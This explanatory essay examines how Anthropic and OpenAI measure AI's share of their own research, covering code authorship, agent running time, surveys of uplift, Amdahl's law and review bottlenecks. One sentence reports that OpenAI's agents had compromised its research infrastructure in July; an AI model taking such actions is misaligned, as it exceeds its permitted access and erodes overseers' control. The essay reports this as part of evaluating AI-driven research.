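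Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor the index from inside the company. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary of the September report, says an external check would need both a method that companies share and validation of the rating model by a third party or another company's model. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. On the day METR published, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish promised the company's own analysis of its speed "in the coming weeks", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

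### From under 1% to 26%

The AL4 share rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. Claude may still have taken over much less than a quarter of Anthropic's research, because the share measures only how much work has reached a single threshold.

AL4 requires AI to do most of the task. Suppose that in a quarter of a company's work, AI does 45% of each task in February and 55% in August, and nothing else changes. All of this work moves from AL3 to AL4, so the AL4 share rises by 25 percentage points. But AI's contribution to the company's total work rises by only 2.5 points (a quarter of 10).

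The average level gives a similar result. If all the work that reached AL4 at Anthropic came from AL3, the average rose by about a quarter of a step on a five-step scale. The average is a crude measure, because the step from AL3 to AL4 may be much bigger or smaller than the step from AL1 to AL2.

A small change in how the rater judges tasks can have the same effect as a small change in the work. When many tasks are close to the threshold, a slightly more generous reading of "close direction" reclassifies many of them. Having one model rerate both months' records blind would reveal such a shift.

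The line can also miss progress. If Claude had gone from AL1 to AL3 on half of the company's work, the AL4 share would not have changed. Claude could therefore have been doing a substantial amount of work in February, when the figure was under 1%. To show all such changes, Anthropic would have to publish the share of work at each level for every month.

Crossing the line with a rise of only ten points, from 45% to 55%, might still change an engineer's working day a great deal. An engineer who has to direct an agent closely can manage only one or two tasks at a time, but one who only supervises can keep several going.

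### Thirty, ten or sixty percent

"26% of AI R&D work" could mean 26% of tasks, of hours or of something else, and the choice can change the result several times over. Suppose a company's staff do ten kinds of task and AI leads three of them: monitoring training runs, answering technical questions and repairing tests. AI then leads 30% of the kinds of task, but those three could make up a much larger or smaller share of the hours.

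| Denominator | Led by AI | Total | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of task | 3 | 10 | 30% |
| Staff hours per month | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Tokens that agents produce per month | 6 billion | 10 billion | 60% |

A token is a unit of text, usually a short word or part of one, that a model reads or writes. The company could publish any of the three percentages as the share of its work that AI leads, and the calculation would be correct.

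The count of tasks is the easiest measure to understand, but it depends on how finely the list is divided. If the company split "monitoring training runs" into four tasks, AI would lead six of thirteen, or 46%, without doing anything new. Epoch AI splits tasks when it expects AI to automate their parts at different times. This is sensible for forecasting, but it means the number of tasks in each phase partly reflects which tasks Epoch AI expects to be easy or hard for AI. The share of its sixty-odd tasks at AL4 would therefore be a poor estimate of the share of the work.

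Staff hours seem more objective, and they show where people's time goes, but a company that weighted its index by current staff hours could report that AI's share of the work was falling as it automated more, because automation reduces the hours. Suppose the three kinds of task took 300 hours a month before AI led them and the other seven took 900, so the three made up 25% of the total. They now take 100 hours, because staff only have to supervise, and their share has dropped to 10%. If the agents improve until 20 hours of supervision are enough, the share will fall to 2% (20 of 920). At AL5, it would be close to zero.

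One solution is to keep counting the three kinds of task at the 300 hours they used to take, so that AI's share stays at 25% however quick the work becomes. But work that nobody did before has no old hours to count. Suppose agents at the imaginary company also build dashboards that nobody would have built by hand, and that would have taken people 400 hours a month. Counting those hours raises AI's share from 25% to 44% (700 of 1,600 hours), although AI hasn't taken over any more work from people.

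A company can also weight tasks by importance. Anthropic's January Economic Index report did this to estimate how much of each occupation Claude can perform. It weighted the tasks people use Claude for by Claude's success rate and by each task's importance within the job. If the three kinds of task had 20% of the total importance at the imaginary company, and agents succeeded on 70% of them, AI's share would be 14%. This measure comes closest to what most people mean by "how much of the job". But someone has to judge how important choosing the next research project is compared with repairing a test, and that judgment could easily double or halve the share.

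AI's share of the work could also be measured in computing power, and Anthropic has published some figures. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that in one week of July 2026, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI R&D, and about 12% of the computing power for AI-driven AI R&D. Assuming that Anthropic counts AI-driven research as part of AI R&D, that research used at most about half of the total, because 12% of any larger share would exceed the computing power used for all safety work. The two figures are also consistent with a much lower share.

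### OpenAI's tokens

OpenAI used Epoch AI's list to sort the tokens that coding agents produced in its research organisation by kind of work. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August, output had grown in every category, notably in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a very small part of the total.

Monitoring runs and answering technical questions also had the two highest known success rates in OpenAI's November figures. People seem to have increased their use of agents for the kinds of work agents do well, which supports OpenAI's caution about its task mix.

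AI could play a large part in planning and still use a small share of its tokens on it, because plans are short. A memo on which of two projects to fund might run to 1,000 tokens, while an agent that rewrites a data pipeline might produce 500,000. If agents wrote every memo, and there were one memo per pipeline, planning would still make up only 0.2% of their tokens. OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities is better evidence of AI's role in planning than the token count.

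Token counts also include the effort spent on failed attempts. An agent that fails nine times before it succeeds produces roughly ten times as many tokens as one that succeeds on the first try. If agents struggle most with inference code, that category's share of tokens will overstate its share of finished work.

The main limitation is that only agents produce these tokens. The total leaves out everything people do by themselves, so OpenAI's chart shows how agents' output is divided up, not how much of the research AI does. Fortune (2026) reported that planning is a minimal share of "the work researchers hand off", but the chart measures planning's share of tokens. If researchers delegated many small planning questions, planning could be a much larger share of delegated work than of tokens.

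OpenAI reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Agents accounted for 76% of all hours worked (3.1 of 4.1), up from less than half before June. This share doesn't measure how much of OpenAI's research AI does, because an hour of an agent's time is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's, and several agents may work on an approach that the researcher then abandons.

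### Who wrote the code?

The most widely quoted figure is that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic in May 2026. According to State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents*, the share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview. The article responds to a viral post which claimed that 80% of the company's engineers had "moved to agents". The post replaced a share of code with a share of engineers. Claude could write 80% of a company's code while every engineer still wrote some by hand, or while a few enthusiasts produced most of Claude's share.

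A headline in The Decoder about the same Anthropic essay gives the figure as over 90%. Both numbers could be right if the higher one includes code that nobody merges, such as throwaway research scripts, but this is a guess.

The share also depends on how the company defines code "authored" by Claude. Suppose every change merged at a company has 100 lines, of which Claude wrote 60 and an engineer wrote 40. Claude's share is 100% if the company credits each change to whoever wrote most of it, and 60% if it credits each line to whoever wrote that line.

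Tracking individual lines is more accurate, but it still requires deciding who gets credit for edits. If Claude writes a function and the engineer changes one number in it, the line with that number could be credited to either of them. If Claude moves a file that a person wrote in 2023 to a new folder, a simple before-and-after comparison of the codebase will show hundreds of new lines by Claude. Renaming a function across the codebase has a similar effect. These mechanical changes are large and agents do them well, so they can raise AI's share even when people still write the difficult parts. Lines of code may also be a poor measure of output.

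Even a perfect count of lines wouldn't show who directed the work. An engineer can decide on the design, tell Claude what each function should do, and check the result before asking for the next one. Claude then writes all of the code, but the work is only at AL3 because the engineer directed it closely. This is how Claude could write more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May and still lead only 26% of its research and engineering in August.

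## Do more code and more agent use mean faster progress?

Anthropic's typical engineer merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and OpenAI's agents together run for more hours than its researchers work. Neither company claims that its research has sped up by as much. These counts show that people use AI heavily, but they don't show whether the next model will be better or arrive sooner.

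OpenAI sorts the evidence in its November report into inputs, process and outputs. Inputs include coding agents, computing power, data and human labour. The process is what researchers do with these inputs, and the outputs are improvements in the models. Most of the striking figures from both companies concern inputs or the process.

### What the companies count

| Count | Definition | Reported figure |
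|---|---|---|
| Merged code (Anthropic) | Lines per engineer per day that enter the shared codebase | 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Agent-workdays (OpenAI) | Agents' running time, in units of eight hours | 3.1 per workday of human labour in mid-August 2026 |
| Agent spending (OpenAI) | The median researcher's daily use, at list prices | Over $600 in mid-August, $2,400 in October |
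| Experiments (OpenAI) | Experiments per active experimenter | Highest in August 2026, in records going back to January 2025 |
| Help requests (OpenAI) | New posts per day in one of the main support channels | Falling |

At Anthropic, lines of code per engineer were flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 when Claude became able to run code, and climbed faster in 2026. The timing makes it very probable that Claude caused the increase. It is much less clear how much extra research the code represents. An agent may write 300 lines where an engineer would have written 100, and some of the code belongs to projects that nobody would have started without an agent. In July, METR (2026) noted that it is difficult to translate the amount of code produced into research productivity.

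Anthropic's essay also reports that current output is eight times the 2024 level in one place and eight times the 2021–2025 level in another. Output was already rising in 2025, so the two factors should differ. If engineers merged twice as much in 2025 as in each of the four earlier years, for example, eight times the 2024 level would be only 6.7 times the five-year average.

The amount of code is growing quickly elsewhere too. According to Anthropic, the code-hosting platform GitHub received about a billion commits in 2025 and by mid-2026 was on course for 14 billion a year. But the world's software is probably not improving 14 times as fast.

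Measuring code by the hours a person would have needed, instead of by lines, would reduce the effect of long-winded code. Epoch AI has tried this with pull requests, which are code changes proposed for colleagues to review. Three AI models estimate how long each pull request would have taken a person, and Epoch AI uses the median. A 300-line change that does an hour's work then counts as one hour. But the models are given only one pull request at a time, so their estimates can't account for code that comes from somewhere else.

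### Running time and spending

The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI's agent-workdays measure how long agents run, not how much useful research they do. If OpenAI counts waiting time, an agent that watches an uneventful training run overnight could add a full workday. A slower model would also raise the count because it takes longer to do the same job.

By October, each researcher was running 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). That is about 46 hours of running time per day, or nearly two agents working around the clock. The August figure of 3.1 was per human workday. If people work five days out of seven, the October figure is about 8 per workday, so running time per workday may have more than doubled since August.

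The Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* adds that by mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth ran at least 16. In its September report, OpenAI based such figures on each day's peak and included subagents (agents started by other agents). A researcher could therefore be counted as running at least 16 agents after making a single request that an agent splits into 16 parts.

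Spending grew just as quickly. The median rose from $600 to $2,400 in about two months, which matches the trend Emberson fitted to OpenAI's data in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. At the 90th percentile, daily use rose from $7,000 to $23,000. These amounts are list prices, and OpenAI has not disclosed what it pays to run the agents. If researchers switch to a model with a higher price per token, their spending rises even if they ask for the same work.

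### Experiments and help requests

Counting experiments measures research more directly than counting tokens, but the number of experiments also depends on how much computing power researchers have. OpenAI says its available computing power has grown significantly since 2025, which could explain much of the rise in experiments per person even without better agents. Researchers could also be running smaller or more careless experiments now that an agent can set them up in minutes.

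The number of experiments can reach a record while work on a company's most important model is restricted. This happened at OpenAI in August, when experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level yet. OpenAI had just placed security restrictions on Astra, its most capable model at the time. In the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers moved most of it to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop, so the total hardly changed.

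Unlike most activity counts, the number of help requests suggests progress when it falls. OpenAI teams that have held office hours for researchers with broken experiments report lower attendance, and one team has stopped holding them. Colleagues say agents are good at solving these problems, which makes help requests the most convincing of OpenAI's activity counts. But better infrastructure would also reduce the number of questions, and people may be asking colleagues in private messages instead. Even if agents now answer all the questions that people no longer bring to office hours, they save only the time people used to spend on them.

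### Amdahl's law

Speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as that part shrinks. Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, gives the overall speedup as

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

where f is the share of the original time that the faster part took, and s is how many times faster it has become. Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and spends 60% of them writing code. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the 24 hours of coding shrink to three. The other 16 hours stay as they were, so the same work now takes 19 hours:

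1 / (0.4 + 0.6 / 8) = 2.1

Even if coding took no time, the other 16 hours would remain, so the speedup could never exceed 2.5 (40 / 16). Once coding takes almost no time, a better coding agent would save the engineer less time than a shorter meeting would.

The law assumes that the other work doesn't grow. If the extra code adds five hours of review, the week's work takes 24 hours, and the speedup falls from 2.1 to 1.7. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck and that staff now produce far more ideas, tools and initiatives than the company can pursue.

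### The review queue

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows 802 developers at a company with a "2x mandate". Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, and AI wrote about 90% of them. The number of developers who reviewed pull requests grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

The company coped partly by skipping human review more often. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there are now 310, and the number with no human review has risen ninefold, from 11 to 99.

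This may be acceptable if the AI reviewer is good. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, grew by a factor of 1.4 per developer, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests. But a revert requires someone to notice a fault, and fewer people are looking. Anthropic estimates that its Claude reviewer would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service.

When people do review AI-written changes, the work goes more slowly. The study compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, those written with AI drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. The extra time colleagues spend on review offsets part of the time an agent saves on writing the code.

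### From code to users

The gains shrink further after code review. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers whose use of AI tools they could observe. They matched developers with similar ones and tracked how activity changed after adoption. Autocomplete raised commits by 40%. The cumulative increase reached 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous ones.

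Developers made 2.8 times as many commits but only 30% more releases, which are the versions of a program they make available to users. Releases per commit therefore fell by more than half. In four major app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage.

The lack of added usage doesn't prove that the new apps are useless, because people have limited time for apps, and a better one may take time from another. Developers may also adopt an agent just as a project gets busy, which matching can't fully rule out. But that would make the agent's effect on commits look too large, so it doesn't support using commits as a measure of finished software.

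Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by weak links, meaning that a product needs several kinds of work and the slowest holds back the rest. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. At zero, the two would work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. An elasticity of 0.25 is still low, so extra AI effort soon adds little unless people do more too.

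### The fourfold poll

AI companies could ask staff how much more they get done instead of relying on counts. Anthropic did this in a March 2026 poll, and the median respondent claimed about four times the output. The question covered only the kinds of projects that staff would have worked on anyway.

By Amdahl's law, coding eight times faster would produce a fourfold overall gain only if coding had taken up 86% of people's time. If it had taken up 60%, even instant coding would not be enough, and AI would also have to speed up much of the rest of their work. This is possible, since researchers also use Claude to analyse results and find faults, but it is a lot to assume.

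Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower and notes that many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or the exact definition. It still thinks a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview also claimed a fourfold productivity gain. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research interprets this to mean that Anthropic would be equally productive without AI if every technical employee worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Redwood calls this serial labour acceleration. It considers a factor of four very unlikely and guesses about 1.55, with low confidence.

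Other definitions of uplift give very different numbers. A company could ask how many more employees it would need to replace its AI, or how much longer last week's work would have taken by hand. Suppose a researcher takes on a project that needs a huge amount of code because Claude can write it quickly. Doing that project by hand might take ten times as long, but without Claude she would have chosen a different project and lost much less than the tenfold figure suggests. A commenter on Redwood Research's post objects to the question about last week's work for this reason. Anthropic tried to avoid the problem by asking about projects people would have pursued regardless, but nobody knows how strictly its staff kept to that wording.

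### Would fourfold labour double progress?

Anthropic treats a doubling of the overall pace of AI progress as a warning sign that AI is dramatically speeding up its own development. It claimed in the system card that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, or about 40 times normal productivity. Redwood thinks about five times would be enough.

Redwood Research gets there in two steps. Research depends on labour, L, and on the computing power available for experiments, C, both measured relative to today:

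research speed = L^0.55 × C^0.45

With four times the labour and the same computing power, research goes 4^0.55 = 2.1 times as fast. Redwood then assumes that research accounts for two thirds of AI progress and that larger training runs provide the remaining third:

progress = 2/3 × research speed + 1/3

This gives about 1.75 times the normal rate of progress, close to Anthropic's threshold of two. Doubling the rate of progress requires labour to speed up 5.3 times. Redwood also cites a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the requirement is around eight times.

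The exponents are guesses. Redwood considers 0.7 or 0.3 for labour somewhat plausible, and with those values a fourfold gain would make progress 2.1 or 1.3 times as fast. The result also depends on how well labour can make up for scarce computing power. Redwood's formula has an elasticity of substitution of 1, which is fairly generous. Economists often use a more general version that allows for other values:

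research speed = (0.55 × L^ρ + 0.45 × C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

The table keeps Redwood's other assumptions and changes only the elasticity.

| Elasticity between labour and computing power | Progress with 4 times the labour | Labour needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Redwood's formula) | 1.8 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.554 | 1.5 times | 40 times |
| 0.25 | 1.2 times | No amount is enough |

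Anthropic's claim is therefore not absurd. It would be right if labour were a rather poor substitute for computing power, with an elasticity of just over 0.55. But a true fourfold gain would still make progress 50% faster, and Anthropic would find that hard to miss. Demirer and colleagues found the value of 0.25 for AI and human effort in software, and nobody knows whether it applies to labour and computing power in AI research.

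OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation what share of their team they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, a question that is easier to convert into uplift. The median answer was 40%. When asked separately about computing power, they said they would give up 30%.

A team willing to lose 40% of its people believes that 60 colleagues with agents can do at least as much as 100 without. That is like multiplying the number of staff by about 1.7. By Redwood's formula, losing 30% of the computing power cancels out a labour speedup of about 1.3. Both figures are far below four and close to Redwood's guess of 1.55. The questions were hypothetical, though, and people may be reluctant to trade away colleagues on any terms. Staff may also have assumed that they could fall back on older agents.

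Another OpenAI poll suggests a larger benefit. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. If that engineer were as useful as an existing team member, choosing the newest model would amount to turning down a doubling of the team. But a new engineer takes months to learn the codebase, and the sample is small and probably includes some enthusiasts.

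### Felt speed and measured speed

Unlike a survey, an experiment can measure whether AI makes developers faster. Between February and June 2025, METR ran one with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 real tasks from their own projects. METR randomly chose the tasks on which developers could use AI. Fortune reports that the developers expected AI to make them faster. Afterwards, they believed it had made them about 20% faster, but they had actually taken 19% longer with it.

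A task that took 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 119 minutes with it, although it felt like 80. If Anthropic's researchers overestimated their speed by the same factor, their fourfold gain would be about 2.7-fold. This is only an illustration, because the tools of early 2025 were much weaker than Mythos Preview and people may judge them differently. The trial is out of date as a measurement of AI's usefulness, but it remains the best evidence that skilled people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

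METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and a larger pool of developers. In February, METR (2026) reported that the results were unreliable, mainly because many more developers declined to take part. They did not want to work without AI, even on only some of their tasks.

Refusals like these probably make the measured benefit too small, because the developers who benefit most from AI have the strongest reason to refuse. Suppose AI cuts working time by half for 50 developers and by a tenth for another 50, an average saving of 30%. If 40 of the first group refuse to join, the trial has 10 developers who save half their time and 50 who save a tenth, and the average saving falls to 17%.

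METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*). Some posts presented METR's update as proof of an 18% productivity gain. The blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) rightly warns against that reading.

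A company could get around the refusals by randomly giving staff either the newest model or the previous one, since fewer people would object to that than to a month without any AI. Each trial would measure only the newer model's benefit over the previous one, but a series of trials could show how these benefits add up. The trials should compare an outcome that comes later than merged code, such as how long teams take to reach a decision about a research idea.

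### What happens to the models

OpenAI's November report also covers where the ideas behind its models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, researchers in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every idea they considered central. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said Codex had supplied key insights. Another had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

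These recollections suggest that AI's role in research is growing, but by much less than running time, which rose elevenfold. The recollections are also hard to verify, and a researcher who has talked to an agent all day may not remember who first proposed an idea.

The models' abilities are the output that matters most. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's internal version shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, but TechRadar notes that it uses a different combination of tests, including the company's own. The higher rate is therefore not evidence of a speedup.

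According to Epoch AI, the index's growth rate rose by 90% in April 2024, around the time that companies turned to reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning. Anthropic didn't release Claude Code until ten months later. A new training method can evidently speed up progress, so a future jump in the index would not by itself show that coding agents had caused it.

Agents may still be contributing even though the line is straight. If each point is harder to gain than the last, researchers may need more and more help to keep the same pace. New models also take months to develop, so agent use in autumn 2026 can hardly have affected the models released that autumn.

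Whether the uplift would be visible in the index depends on its size. By Redwood's formula, an uplift of 1.55 makes progress about 18% faster, which would raise the yearly gain from 14 points to 16.5. The 90% confidence intervals for individual models are about three to seven points wide, so a difference of 2.5 points would be very hard to detect after one year. A fourfold uplift would raise the gain to about 25 points a year. If Anthropic's researchers were right in March 2026, and rival companies had similar help, a rise that steep should be visible in the models of 2027.

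## What is missing when one company supplies all the evidence?

Nearly everything the public knows about AI's research work at Anthropic comes from Anthropic, and the same is true of OpenAI. Even if every published figure is correct, each one describes one company's staff doing that company's work with its own tools, and the company chose which figures to release. These conditions bias the results in different directions, so the figures are not necessarily too high.

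### Unusual staff with unusual budgets

People who build AI systems are probably better than most at using them, which should raise the success rate. Anthropic's study of Claude Code users gives an idea of how much. It covers about 400,000 sessions that some 235,000 people ran between October 2025 and April 2026. A model rated each person's expertise in the task, partly by how precisely they framed their requests and what they asked Claude to check. This expertise is different from coding skill. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if she tells Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce.

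The study's strict rule requires full success and hard evidence of it. Novices met it in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for people with at least intermediate expertise. Anthropic compared sessions from the same month with the same kind of work, subject and estimated value, so the gap doesn't simply reflect experts choosing different tasks. The gap was proportionally larger among sessions that ran into trouble, where experts met the rule in 15% and novices in 4%. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions, while other groups abandoned 5–7% of theirs.

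With the same agent, a workforce of experts could therefore have twice the success rate of a workforce of novices. But the difference between intermediate users and experts is small, so an AI company's figures may apply fairly well to other companies whose staff know their own field. The study may exaggerate the effect of expertise. The model rated expertise from the transcript, and one of its cues was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. Users may look more expert just because their session is going well.

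Skilled staff can also lower the measured success rate. If an expert points out a subtle fault, the session fails under the no-corrections rule that Anthropic applies to its own staff. A novice might accept the same work, and the session would pass unless the judge caught the fault.

Staff at these companies also get new models before customers do. Their figures therefore help show what the best AI can do, but they are too optimistic for customers until those models are released.

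Budgets have a similar effect. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's usage costs $2,400 a day, or about $50,000 over a month of 21 working days. Few employers would pay that much, and a budget that large lets a researcher run the same task several times and keep the best result. An agent that succeeds on 46% of attempts would have an 84% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts (1 − 0.54³). In practice the gain would be smaller, because an agent tends to repeat its mistakes and someone has to recognise the good attempt.

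Even within OpenAI, researchers are unusual. Their use of agents is growing faster than that of other teams, and their spending varies widely. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that in August the 90th-percentile researcher spent more than ten times as much as the median one.

Working inside an AI company probably helps agents as well. An engineer there who sees agents fail because they can't read an internal dashboard may be able to fix it that afternoon, while a hospital would have to wait for its software supplier. But AI companies can also make work harder for agents. After OpenAI discovered in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service that runs training environments and restored it with significant additional restrictions. Those restrictions may have caused some of the later failures.

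### Beyond software and AI research

Most of the work in these records is software and AI research. Agents have an advantage there because they can run their code and see whether it works, so one would expect them to do worse in other jobs, though the wider evidence is less clear.

In Anthropic's study, people in software occupations met the strict rule for success in 30% of their sessions and people in other occupations in 26%. Among sessions that produced code, each of the ten largest occupations came within seven percentage points of software engineers. A coding background evidently matters little for success with Claude Code, but these results aren't evidence about the rest of a lawyer's or a manager's job, because nearly three quarters of the sessions consisted of writing, fixing, testing or operating software. The users had also chosen the tool themselves, all of them were Anthropic's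 customers, and Anthropic's model labelled the sessions. The study also leaves out non-interactive use, in which no person exchanges messages with Claude. Anthropic says such use is a substantial share of activity.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at MIT FutureTech, a research lab, avoided some of these problems by setting the tasks themselves. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, they wrote realistic examples of more than 3,000 text-based tasks from O\*NET, the US catalogue of occupations, and gave them to more than 40 models. People with experience in the relevant jobs gave the answers over 17,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits as at least minimally sufficient.

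By that standard, the models succeeded 60% of the time on average. Across job families, the rate ranged from 47% in legal work to 73% in the text-based part of installation, maintenance and repair. On tasks that take a person three to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025. A year later, OpenAI's agents succeeded on only 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks.

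Older models were rated higher on ordinary jobs in the MIT study than newer ones were on OpenAI's own work. Much of the difference probably comes from how success was judged. Evaluators in the MIT study read an answer and imagined a manager's reaction, whereas OpenAI's September method required evidence of how the work turned out. AI research may also be harder than most office work, in which case OpenAI's records understate what its agents could do elsewhere.

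The MIT results show how much the standard matters. For minimally sufficient answers from all models together, the fitted curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 1.09 − 0.31 log₁₀ t

where p is the chance of success and t is the time a person would need, in minutes. Setting p to one half gives a 50% horizon of about 55 hours. If the answer has to be of average quality, the two numbers become 0.62 and 0.30, and the horizon drops to about two hours. No task longer than a minute reaches 50% if the answer has to be of superior quality. The models, tasks and evaluators are the same in all three cases.

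The curve is also much flatter than OpenAI's. The success rate falls from 60% to about 52% when tasks are ten times as long, while at OpenAI in October it fell from 46% to 35% when tasks were only twice as long. In most job families, Mertens and colleagues could not detect any effect of length. A time horizon measured on AI research therefore can't be applied to law or management, where length may have little to do with difficulty.

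The study has its own biases. It used GPT-4 to discard tasks where AI seemed likely to save less than 10% of the time, so the results provide little evidence about work that AI barely helps with. Its newest models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are now more than a year old. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy and an unnamed technology company funded the study.

### What the company gets to choose

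A company that publishes its own records chooses what to measure, how to define it, which period to cover and when to publish. Anthropic (2026) concedes part of this problem in a post on opening its usage data to outside researchers. The company writes that the analyses AI companies publish often answer their own questions rather than the ones outside researchers would have asked.

The choice of definition affects how others repeat a figure. OpenAI reports 3.1 "agent-workdays of effort" for each workday of human labour. This figure measures running time, but Kahn's article opens with the claim that the agents produce more than three days of research output for every day people work. A less suggestive unit, such as "agent-hours", might have prevented the mistake.

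The choice of period can create a trend when monthly rates are noisy. Suppose an agent's true success rate stays at 50%, and each month's figure comes from 50 sessions. The lowest of three such months will be about six points too low on average, so a chart that starts there will tend to show a six-point rise without any real change. OpenAI's first series began in January, and the rates it highlights in its second begin in March. The method changed in between, which may explain the later start. The rise from 23% to 46% is also too large to come from the choice of starting month alone.

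OpenAI published its second report on the day it launched GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Infobae. A launch draws attention to the report's figures, but they end in October, when OpenAI's staff may have been using several models. A customer who reads the figures as a description of the new model could overestimate or underestimate its capability.

These choices will probably flatter the company, because good news is easier to announce. If a company tracks ten measures and publishes only the three that have changed most, every number can be correct and readers will still get an exaggerated impression of how much has changed.

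### The automated research intern

OpenAI's claim to have built an "automated research intern" combines all of these choices. According to The Information, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that he believed OpenAI would have one by September 2026. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". OpenAI had set and defined the goal, measured its own progress and declared success. Kahn notes that the post appeared under the company's name, without an individual author.

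OpenAI's definition covers "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person several days. It doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much direction it may receive. An agent could satisfy it while finishing only one three-day task in twenty, or while needing a new instruction every hour.

The wording also seems to have softened. In March, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the goal as an "autonomous AI research intern" for tasks that would take a person a few days. That sounds like a system that works mostly alone, which the phrase "under human direction" doesn't require. The difference may come from the journalist's choice of words, but it matters a great deal for judging whether OpenAI reached the goal.

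The September report shows that researchers were giving agents longer tasks, but the longest band it discusses is four to eight hours, so it gives no success rate for tasks of several days. In the November figures, the unaided success rate in that band was still only 35% for October, so when OpenAI made the announcement, agents working without help were probably still failing most tasks that would take a person a full working day.

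The same figures allow a rough guess about longer tasks. The curve that fits OpenAI's two October rates has a 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes and a steepness of 0.66. If it continued to three working days, or 24 hours, unaided agents would succeed

1 / (1 + (24 / 2.22)^0.66) = 17%

of the time. With the March curve, the figure would be about 3%. Two points are a weak basis for extrapolating this far, and the real rate could easily be half or double that. But it would be surprising if agents could complete most three-day tasks by themselves while failing about two thirds of the tasks that take four to eight hours.

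OpenAI may still be right that it has a useful intern. Human interns also need plenty of direction, and managers expect them to ask questions during a three-day assignment. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. He is well placed to compare the two, although his employer sells the model.

For a fair test, OpenAI would have to set the rules before looking at the results. It could draw 50 well-defined tasks of two to five days from its researchers' plans, allow one intervention per day, and have the people who requested the work grade it a month later. If agents succeeded on more than half, few people would object to calling them "interns".

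The closest thing to an outside test covered a similar length of time but more open-ended work. Peter Kirgis and colleagues published the study in July 2026, and AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* summarises it. They gave agents the main research questions from two unpublished AI papers, along with six days, thousands of dollars in model credits and computing power. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have seen the answers in training or found them online. The researchers who wrote the papers, after spending months on the same questions themselves, then reviewed the results.

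The agents did all the engineering, and each wrote a complete paper. The authors unambiguously rejected both. They found some of the agents' initial ideas impressive, but the agents had quickly dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. They finished with hours to spare and more than half of their credits unspent. An automated review had identified many of the problems the authors later found, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats.

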